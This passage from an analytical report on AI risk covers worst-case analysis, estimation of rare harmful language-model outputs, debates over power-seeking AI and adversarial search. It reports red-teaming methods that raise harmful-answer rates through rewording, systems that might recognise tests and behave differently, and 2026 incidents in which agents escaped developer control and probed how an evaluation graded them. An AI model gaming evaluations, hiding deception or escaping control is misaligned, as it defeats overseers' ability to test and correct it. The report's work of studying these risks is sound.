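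People who hold this view don't have to reject every risk. Garrabrant called certainty that an AI system will be safe "an impossibly high standard" and wanted developers to understand AI systems as deeply as engineers understand steam engines or rockets. Carlsmith argued that the standard should depend on the stakes. A bridge doesn't have to survive a nuclear attack, but a store for a virus that could kill nearly everyone should. In 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent. Someone who expects an opponent to look for the worst case can therefore still estimate probabilities, which the minimax rule ignores.

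### When chance disturbs the opponent's aim

Computer scientists have found that worst-case standards can be misleadingly harsh. The simplex method solves problems such as choosing the most profitable mix of products to make from limited supplies. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner towards the best one. It is usually fast, but mathematicians have built problems on which some versions visit every corner, which can mean more than a billion of them when there are 30 quantities to choose.

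Average-case analysis doesn't fully explain why the method works so well in practice. Spielman and Teng (2002) pointed out that a good result on one random distribution of problems says little about another, and perhaps little about the problems people really have. They therefore combined the two approaches. In smoothed analysis, an opponent chooses the problem, and then chance disturbs it slightly. If *T*(*x*) is the time the method takes on problem *x*, and *r* is a random disturbance of typical size *σ*, the smoothed time is

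max over *x* of the average of *T*(*x* + *r*).

If *σ* is zero, this is the worst case. As *σ* grows, the opponent's choice matters less and the result approaches an average. Spielman and Teng proved in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed time that grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power) as the problem gets larger or the disturbance smaller. In the SciLogs interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman credited Teng with the image of someone trying to build a bad example while wearing boxing gloves. Bad examples exist, but making one takes more precision than the gloves allow.

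A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much the gloves help. A system accepts any number between 0 and 1 and fails only in a gap one millionth wide. Random inputs cause a failure once in a million times, but an opponent who knows where the gap is can cause one every time. Now suppose that random noise shifts each input by up to 0.001 in either direction. An opponent who aims at the middle of the gap then hits it only once in 2,000 attempts, which is still 500 times as often as random inputs do.

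| Who chooses the input | Chance of failure per attempt |
|---|---|
| Chance alone | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An opponent whose aim chance disturbs | 1 in 2,000 |
| An opponent with perfect aim | 1 in 1 |

An attacker who can make 2,000 attempts without being stopped has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the disturbance protects people best when failed attempts use up his resources or attract notice. It also helps less if the gap is wide. Weather, traffic and nervous accomplices disturb a terrorist's attempts whether he likes it or not. Someone who types a request to an AI system can choose every character exactly, although a developer could add the disturbance by randomly rewording each request before the system processes it.

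### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Smoothed analysis requires a mathematical description of how a system fails, which nobody has for a large language model. Researchers have instead developed ways to estimate the likelihood of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A model's answers to the same request vary by chance, so a request it usually refuses may produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic called the probability of such an answer the request's elicitation probability. They measured it for a few hundred requests to predict the highest value among many thousands.

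Their prediction relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. They found that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* requests, −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives about 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 requests, and then 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000. The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test set.

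They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests. A factor of ten is a large error for someone setting an insurance premium, but a developer who would otherwise have seen no failures could still use the forecast.

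Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then sampled answers from it and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give those answers, the original's rate is one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would probably contain none.

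They also found that models which seemed safe often had rare failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, were 0.3 and 18 per cent.

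Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues used another AI system to reword each request 25 times, without trying to break the models' defences. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 28 per cent chance with the worst rewording. The first estimate is far too small for direct testing to confirm, but even a rough version of the comparison supports Garrabrant's argument, because choosing the worst of only 25 versions turned a negligible risk into a large one. The result also complicates the idea of protecting a model by rewording requests, since a random rewording could make a harmless request dangerous.

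Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They adjusted a copy of a model so that it often did the rare thing they were looking for, then corrected for the change. They estimated probabilities as small as one in a billion, which direct testing would need about 100 billion samples to measure to within 10 per cent. But they used small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word, so that they could check the answers. They also warned that if the adjusted copy misses one of the ways an event can happen, the estimate can be far too low without the usual checks detecting a problem.

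Underestimating a risk may do more harm than overestimating it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models and found that one that tended to overestimate often did worse when they penalized both kinds of error about equally, but could do better when they penalized underestimates heavily. An opponent strengthens the case for the heavier penalty, because if he compares many weaknesses and uses the one that works best, he is likely to choose one that the developers underestimated.

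These methods suit inert hazards, such as a chance failure during ordinary use by very many people. They can also forecast what happens when many attackers draw on the same stock of tricks. Jones and colleagues simulated such attackers, who didn't adapt, and acknowledged that real ones might change their requests after seeing how a model responded. Yang and colleagues distinguished the chance that a model fails on a given input from an opponent's search for inputs that make it fail.

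A misaligned system would cause a further problem, because the forecasts assume that the model behaves the same way during and after testing. If the system could recognise a test, its measured chance of failure could be tiny for every request in the test set. Using the unsafe version would not reveal this, because the weights depend on how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer during the test.

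Jones and colleagues suggested repeating the forecasts on the requests a model receives after release. Developers could then track changes in the requests, including those made by attackers, and estimate how long they could keep the model in use at low risk. This would let them respond before many small failures added up, but an opponent who needed only one success might succeed before they responded.

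## The view that the picture of AI as an adversary is overdrawn

Worst-case standards are expensive, and the case for them is strongest if AI involves an opponent, either a person who misuses a system or a system with aims of its own. Some philosophers and computer scientists think writers on AI risk assume such an opponent too readily. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the arguments that an advanced system would try to take power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can manage AI much as they have managed other technologies. Others expect a catastrophe that no person or machine is trying to cause.

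### From useful power to total power

The arguments Thorstad examines rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things help with almost any goal. A system built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither could pursue its goal once switched off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue such things.

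Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that Bostrom ran together. He does not dispute that power would help agents with many different goals, but he distinguishes this from the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue power. The argument for catastrophe also requires that they pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek to rule the world, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

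People who fear power-seeking AI answer that developers may well build systems without scruples about disempowering people. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but he points out that the term includes trivial cases, such as a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

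The usual evidence for such severe faults comes from much simpler programs. When researchers rewarded one program for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that language models understand instructions far better than these programs did. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

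The refusal is weak evidence about how a system would act. It shows that the model can give the right reasons, but a system that wanted to pass a test would give the same ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad similarly accepted that a system might understand why disempowering humanity is wrong and still not be moved by it, but he said that people who expect this have to argue for it.

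### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on the best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which brings a reward, and it discounts future rewards by a factor *γ* at each step. They define the power of a state *s* as

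Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent can obtain starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two states, where it can move between them or stay put. Someone assigns the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states at random. If the agent is very patient, the power of a state is roughly the best reward the agent can reach from there, averaged over the possible arrangements. This is 2 for shutdown and about 2.67 for the room. The best reward is in the room in four of the six arrangements. If the room had nine states, avoiding shutdown would be best in nine arrangements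 out of ten.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If one state offers every option that another does, and perhaps more, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. They concluded that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, and conjectured that very patient ones would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

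Thorstad objects that the theorem's conclusion about avoiding shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. In the theorem, power means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that in order to help people or save whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose argument began as a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*. Gallow agrees that rational agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might reduce those options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

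Thorstad also thinks that, by the theorem's logic, the problem would be too easy to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the system can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states and the room has nine, a random assignment of rewards puts the best one in Dreamland 69 per cent of the time. Developers could then make most systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Someone might reply that a clever system would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off, but this gives up the method of counting, because the number of states would no longer predict what the system does.

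His last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, helping her would be the best choice in only a quarter of the arrangements. Yet a longer list of possible crimes does not make him more dangerous. His values come from his upbringing and capacity to learn, and a system's values would come from its design and training, about which the theorem assumes almost nothing.

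This is a strong case against inferring what AI systems will want from the number of things they could want. Other philosophers are less dismissive of the broader idea. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim might predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work, maintain that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours and that attempts to align them have an uninspiring record. Goldstein also co-wrote the work that Thorstad cites for the view that language models have a good grasp of morality, so Goldstein does not take that grasp to settle the matter.

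The best reply to Thorstad is that he demands too much. He asks for proof that a wide range of agents would be likely to seek total power, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of them do. If developers released 1,000 independent systems, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of seeking such power, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would seek it. This figure is not a forecast, because developers train real systems by similar methods on similar data, so the systems are not independent. Still, the lack of a general tendency to seek total power would not make the danger negligible.

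An AI system can also be an optimizing adversary without aiming to rule anything. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Thorstad's critique therefore gives much stronger reason to lower the probability of the largest losses than to think that AI systems will not look for gaps in defences.

### AI as a normal technology

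Narayanan and Kapoor object to the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that "normal" does not mean mundane. He and Kapoor expect AI to change society just as much while remaining a tool, but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because their owners first had to rebuild them around production lines.

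Their argument depends on distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI systems may become more capable indefinitely, but they think people can decide how much power those systems get. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt this, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims.

To prevent accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation and on companies' interest in avoiding failure. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this approach works less well when harms are hard to trace to a product, as with social media.

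Proponents of this view think that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud no matter who or what wrote the message. Controls on dangerous materials also work against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less important tasks, so one that badly misread its instructions would never be given such work. This answers the fear of a powerful machine that takes an order too literally well, but a misaligned system that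 could recognise a test might do well at every early task. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. They point out that developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. So even on their account, safety from such a system depends on defenders being better at detecting deception than the system is at hiding it.

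### Speculative risks and general resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends mainly on events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, like the asteroid risk, and they oppose basing drastic policies on estimates of its probability. Insurers can price car accidents from past cases, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no past cases or precise model to work from, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

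The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that policymakers can set speculative risks aside. Weitzman would have disputed it too, since he thought a chance of disaster deserved more attention because it was vague. The comparison with the asteroid YR4 also makes uncertainty about AI look easier to resolve than it may be. Astronomers could resolve their uncertainty by looking longer because observing YR4 did not change how it behaved. Research on an AI system that might conceal its aims could leave the uncertainty unchanged or produce false reassurance.

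Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience rather than calculations of expected loss. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm from whatever shocks occur, through measures such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and better technical expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few organisations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. This is close to the advice Golany and colleagues gave for facing an opponent, though reached by different reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of their preferred measures, including open release of models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

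They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would limit how formidable an AI opponent could be. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence is going against both predictions, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035.

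In September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control, Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their position in the newsletter essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing rather than in widespread use. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

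They still saw the incidents mainly as security failures, and thought that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do, and thought companies would achieve more by spending extra money on control, meaning restrictions outside the model, than on alignment. Other commentators objected to the language people used to describe the incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

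Even an AI system that is not rebellious can need safeguards that withstand a search for gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control of AI agents is not a solved problem and has to improve as the agents do, a requirement that does not apply to a river wall. In practice, they now recommend planning for agents that behave like opponents, but they reject the assumption that those agents will cause a catastrophe.

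They also found the incidents somewhat reassuring, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. But people learn mainly about the agents that hide badly, so although the incidents show that some warnings arrive early, they don't show how many agents went unnoticed.

### Catastrophe without an opponent

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that sorting AI dangers into accidents and misuse is incomplete, because both categories focus on the last person or machine in a chain of events. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation and therefore what it makes sense for them to do.

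Nuclear deterrence is one of their examples. A country feels safe from attack if it could still strike back, which depends on hiding some of its missiles, for instance in submarines. If AI made hidden missiles easier to find, each side in a crisis might fear losing its missiles and have more reason to fire first. A war could follow even if every system worked properly and neither government wanted one.

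A climate-style damage function relating the accuracy of sensors to the probability of war would work badly here. Governments would respond to better sensors by building decoys or more missiles, or by putting their forces on higher alert, and each response would change the relationship. Although the AI in this example is no one's opponent, the governments are opponents of each other, so an analyst would still have to model their choices.

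*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes a slower danger, in which people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. If AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions will have less reason to serve them. Companies and governments that rely more on AI may outcompete the rest, and changes in one area may speed up changes in others.

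Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If half the workforce went on strike, the government would lose 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies later provided most of the revenue and only 10 per cent came from people's work, the same strike would cost the government 5 per cent. Workers would still have the right to strike, but striking would put only an eighth as much financial pressure on the government.

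This process has a lot in common with warming. Many people make separate decisions that seem reasonable, the effects build up slowly, and they may be hard to reverse by the time they are obvious. If one country restricted AI, some business would move abroad, much as heavy industry may leave a country that taxes carbon. An economist could try to forecast that shift from costs and prices. Companies that profit from AI would probably lobby against restrictions, but climate policy faces similar opposition.

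A damage function could therefore be used in principle, with the share of work that AI does replacing temperature, but it would need a different measure of loss. Economists usually express climate damage as lost consumption, and people might at first consume much more as they lost influence. Consumption can rise 55-fold in Jones's growth model, so most of that process would count as an improvement. An analyst would have to measure something like people's ability to change course, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how quickly that ability would disappear.

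Narayanan and Kapoor take harms of this general kind seriously, including inequality, concentration of power and the decline of the free press. They think these matter more than rogue machines if AI is a normal technology, but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Someone who does fear an adversary might reply that a misaligned system would gain more from people handing over their influence than from fighting them for it, so an adversary could emerge during a slow loss of control that began without one. A damage function fitted to the early years would not show the change.

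### Which AI risks are inert

How a danger responds to a defence depends on what, or who, produces it.

| Source of harm | What may happen when people add a defence | Would a climate-style damage function serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary use | The errors become rarer or less harmful | Yes, if developers can test on representative cases |
| Deliberate misuse | Attackers change target or method | Only as a baseline for the present defences |
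| Rivalry between states | Rivals change their weapons and plans | No, because the loss depends on their choices |
| Gradual loss of influence | Use of AI moves to other firms or countries | Possibly, with a measure of loss other than consumption |
| A system with conflicting aims | The system looks for a way round | No |

The same fault can belong in more than one category. A rare failure is an inert hazard while customers come across it by chance, but not once a criminal goes looking for it. An engineer who fits a damage function to accidental failures therefore assumes that nobody has a reason to cause them.

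Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Kulveit and his co-authors all think that building a very capable system is not enough to cause a catastrophe, since it would not naturally turn on its makers. They differ widely on how worried to be. Thorstad suggests that weaker arguments for AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Kulveit and his co-authors accept that a catastrophe is possible but think it does not require an adversary.

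The two positions also conflict over what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread through the economy under human supervision, and they expect organisations to stay safe by trusting only systems that have proved reliable. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, reliability makes the problem worse, because people will hand over the most work, and eventually the most influence, to the most reliable systems.

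## Whether an opponent's search makes the tail of losses fatter

If an opponent's search for faults made the tail of losses fatter, Weitzman's theorem would apply more strongly to an opponent than to the climate. Whether the search does this depends on how much losses vary between possible attacks and how well defenders can guess how hard an opponent will search. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is cited, and use standard results about extreme values.

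### The worst of many attacks

Suppose that many harmful events are possible, and that the loss from each is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let *S*(*x*) be the chance that a single event would cause a loss greater than *x*. With an inert hazard, one of the events happens at random, so the chance of a loss greater than *x* is just *S*(*x*). An opponent examines *n* of the events, learns how much harm each would do, and carries out the worst. The number *n* is his search effort. The loss stays at or below *x* only if all *n* events would cause *x* or less, so the chance that he causes more than *x* is

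1 − (1 − *S*(*x*))ⁿ.

When *n* × *S*(*x*) is small, the result is almost equal to *n* × *S*(*x*). Angell and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the chance that the worst of *n* new requests to an AI model exceeds a given level of risk.

In a power law with tail index *t* and a smallest loss of 1, *S*(*x*) is *x*⁻ᵗ, so the opponent's chance of causing an extreme loss is about *n* × *x*⁻ᵗ. If *t* is 1.5, a loss twice as large is about 2.8 times rarer for both the opponent and the inert hazard. The opponent's tail therefore has the same index and is no fatter, although every extreme loss is about *n* times more likely.

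The same expression also shows that multiplying the chance of every extreme loss by *n* is equivalent to multiplying the losses themselves by *n* to the power 1/*t*. With *n* at 1,000 and *t* at 1.5, the losses become 100 times larger. *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, 2009) gives the same rate of growth for the largest of many draws from a power law. Its exponent is one higher than the tail index because it describes the density of the distribution.

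In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, *S*(*x*) is exp(−*x*). Searching over *n* attacks again makes extreme losses about *n* times more likely, but here it adds only the natural logarithm of *n* to their size, or about 6.9 for 1,000 attacks. The median, which the opponent's loss exceeds half the time, is one measure of the typical loss.

| Attacks examined | Median loss, power law with index 1.5 | Median loss, exponential with mean 1 |
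|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 28 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,800 | 14.2 |

Averages behave similarly. When the opponent examines 1,000 attacks, the average loss rises from 3 to about 268 under the power law and from 1 to about 7.5 under the exponential. A search over a fixed number of attacks *n*, however large, can't make a finite average infinite. The worst of *n* losses is never greater than their sum, so the search can multiply the average by at most *n*.

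### When nobody knows how hard the opponent looks

Defenders rarely know *n*, the number of attacks an opponent examines. If they can assign a probability to each possible value, they can use the average of *n* to calculate the chance of an extreme loss. An opponent who is equally likely to examine 10 attacks or 100,000 is about as likely to cause a very extreme loss as one who always examines 50,005, and the tail index is the same for both.

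This works only if *n* has a finite average. Suppose the chance that the opponent examines at least *m* attacks is *m*⁻ᵛ, with *v* less than 1, which makes the average infinite. Under the power law, about one attack in *x*ᵗ causes a loss greater than *x*, so the opponent has to examine roughly *x*ᵗ attacks to find one. The chance that he examines that many is (*x*ᵗ)⁻ᵛ, or *x*⁻ᵗᵛ. The tail index of the losses is therefore *t* × *v*, which is lower than *t*, so the tail is fatter.

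If *t* is 1.5 and *v* is 0.5, the index falls to 0.75. The table compares three cases, all with the same power law for the loss from a single attack.

| Loss greater than | One event at random | Worst of exactly 1,000 | Worst of an unknown number (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 565 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 18,000 |

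Half the time, the opponent in the last column examines fewer than four attacks. He is much less likely than the opponent who always examines 1,000 to cause a loss greater than 100, but far more likely to cause one greater than a million. Li, Alderson and colleagues note that a power law with an index of 1 or less has an infinite average (*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, 2005). The expected loss from this opponent is therefore infinite, although a single random event causes an average loss of only 3. If *v* were 0.8, the index would be 1.2 and the expected loss would be finite.

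The result resembles Weitzman's theorem, in which uncertainty about the scale of a bell curve produces a fat tail. But uncertainty about search effort has a weaker effect, because it produces a fat tail only if the tail of losses already follows a power law. If losses follow an exponential distribution, an opponent needs about exp(*x*) attacks to find one that causes a loss greater than *x*, and the chance that the opponent examines that many is exp(−*vx*). This tail is still exponential, and when *v* is 0.5 it thins out as slowly as an exponential with a mean of 2. For the same *v*, a bell curve also keeps a thin tail, as if its standard deviation had grown by about 41 per cent.

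An exponential tail would become fat only if the uncertainty about *n* were much greater. For example, if the chance that an opponent examines more than *m* attacks were 1 divided by the logarithm of *m*, the opponent would be half as likely to examine more than a trillion trillion attacks as more than a trillion. It is hard to think of evidence that would justify such a belief.

A randomly stopped maximum is the largest of a random number of draws. In *Randomly stopped maximum and maximum of sums with consistently varying distributions*, Andrulytė, Manstavičius and Šiaulys (2017) study the conditions under which its distribution belongs to a particular heavy-tailed class, allowing the draws to come from different distributions.

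No real opponent can examine an unlimited number of attacks, so the average search effort is always finite in practice. But if the limit is high, it may make little difference to the losses people care about. In the example with an index of 0.75, a limit of a million attacks would leave the fatter tail in place for losses up to about 10,000. The index would return to 1.5 only well beyond that.

### The cost of searching

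Defenders might be this uncertain about search effort because they don't know what searching costs. Suppose the opponent decides in advance how many attacks to examine, values the loss he causes at its full amount, and bears a cost *c* for each attack he examines. Under the power law, he does best to examine about (1.79/*c*)³ attacks, which is about 1,000 if *c* is 0.18. If the cost halves, he examines eight times as many attacks and the average loss quadruples. Under the exponential, he does best to examine about 1/*c* attacks, so halving the cost doubles his search but adds only about 0.7 to the average loss.

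AI tools that lower the cost of looking for weaknesses would therefore matter far more if losses follow a power law. They would also make search effort harder to predict. If defenders think that *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, they give enough weight to very low costs that *v* is 1/3, and the tail index of losses falls from 1.5 to 0.5. This does not happen if defenders can be sure that each attempt costs the opponent at least some minimum amount, even a small one.

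An opponent with a fixed budget may also have to choose between many crude attempts and fewer good ones. Jones and colleagues studied this choice for testers who wanted an AI model to give harmful answers. The testers could write requests with a cheaper model or with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per request. The cheaper model was sometimes the better choice because it could write many more requests. The researchers' forecasts picked the right model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the model that was right more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

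### Relaxing the assumptions

The search model assumes that losses are independent and have no upper limit, and that the opponent knows what each attack would do and wants the largest possible loss. Each assumption tends to make the opponent more dangerous.

Attacks often depend on the same weakness, so examining one reveals a lot about the others. If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten groups and all the attacks in a group cause the same loss, the opponent is choosing from only ten losses. The median loss under the power law is then 6.1 instead of 128. However the attacks depend on each other, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks exceeds *x* is at most *n* × *S*(*x*). A search of fixed size therefore never makes the tail fatter.

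An opponent may also misjudge the attacks. If he correctly identifies the worst of 1,000 only one time in ten, and otherwise picks at random, he makes extreme losses about 100 times more likely than random choice would, instead of 1,000 times. If his aims have nothing to do with the defenders' losses, he is no more likely to cause an extreme loss than if he chose at random. A thief who avoids very destructive attacks because they attract the police may be even less likely to cause one.

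If losses have a ceiling, there is no tail above it, and an opponent's search mostly raises the chance of reaching it. Suppose that no loss can exceed 1,000 because that is everything the defenders have. A random event reaches the ceiling about once in 32,000 times. An opponent who picks the most damaging of 1,000 attacks reaches it about 3 per cent of the time, and one who picks from a million almost always does. Extinction is such a ceiling, so for the most extreme fears about AI, the probability of reaching it matters more than the tail index.

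The opponent might also carry out every attack he examines, not just the worst. For a wide class of heavy-tailed losses, the chance of an extreme total depends almost entirely on the largest single loss, as *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021) explains. Under the power law, 1,000 attacks would cause an average total loss of 3,000, compared with 268 from the worst one alone, but the total would be hardly more likely than the worst single loss to exceed a very high threshold.

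When thin-tailed losses add up, their total can take on the fat tail of the number of attacks, according to *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*. Suppose each attack causes an average loss of 1 with an exponential tail, and the opponent examines at least *m* attacks with probability *m* to the power −0.5. If he carries out only the worst one, the loss exceeds 30 about once in two million times, but if he carries out all of them, the total exceeds 10,000 about 1 per cent of the time. Software that repeats a small fraud very many times could therefore produce a fat tail even if no single fraud could be large.

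### Random failures and targeted attacks in networks

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared chance with a simple kind of search in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They removed nodes (the points in a network, such as computers) either at random or in order, starting with the node that had the most links. They recorded how the average distance in links between the remaining nodes changed, and how many nodes they had to remove before the network broke into small pieces.

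They began with two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the exponential network, most nodes had close to the average of four links. They grew the scale-free network by adding nodes that tended to link to nodes that already had many links, so the number of links per node followed a power law. By Magnien and colleagues' approximation, the best-connected node would have about 200 links in such a scale-free network and about 14 in the exponential network. An attacker therefore gains far more from choosing his target in the scale-free network.

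Both networks responded as this difference would suggest. In the exponential network, the average distance rose at about the same rate whether nodes were removed at random or by the attacker. In the scale-free network, the distance didn't change when 5 per cent of the nodes failed at random, but doubled when the attacker removed the best-connected 5 per cent.

Albert and colleagues also tested maps of real networks.

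| Network | Nodes lost at random | Best-connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential model | Breaks up at about 28% | Distance rises about as fast as with random losses |
| Scale-free model | Shrinks slowly without breaking up suddenly | Breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet, 6,209 nodes | Distance unchanged at 2.5% | Distance more than triples at 2.5%; breaks up at about 3% |
| Sample of the web, 325,729 pages | Large core survives heavy losses | Breaks up at about 6.7% |

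Their paper estimated that about 0.33 per cent of the Internet's routers were down at any time, and that the Internet could absorb nearly eight times that rate of random failure without longer paths between routers. Someone who studied only random failures would have concluded that the network was very safe. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* reports the same contrast in the same type of model. Random failures barely changed how efficiently the network connected its nodes, while removing the best-connected nodes quickly lengthened the paths between the others.

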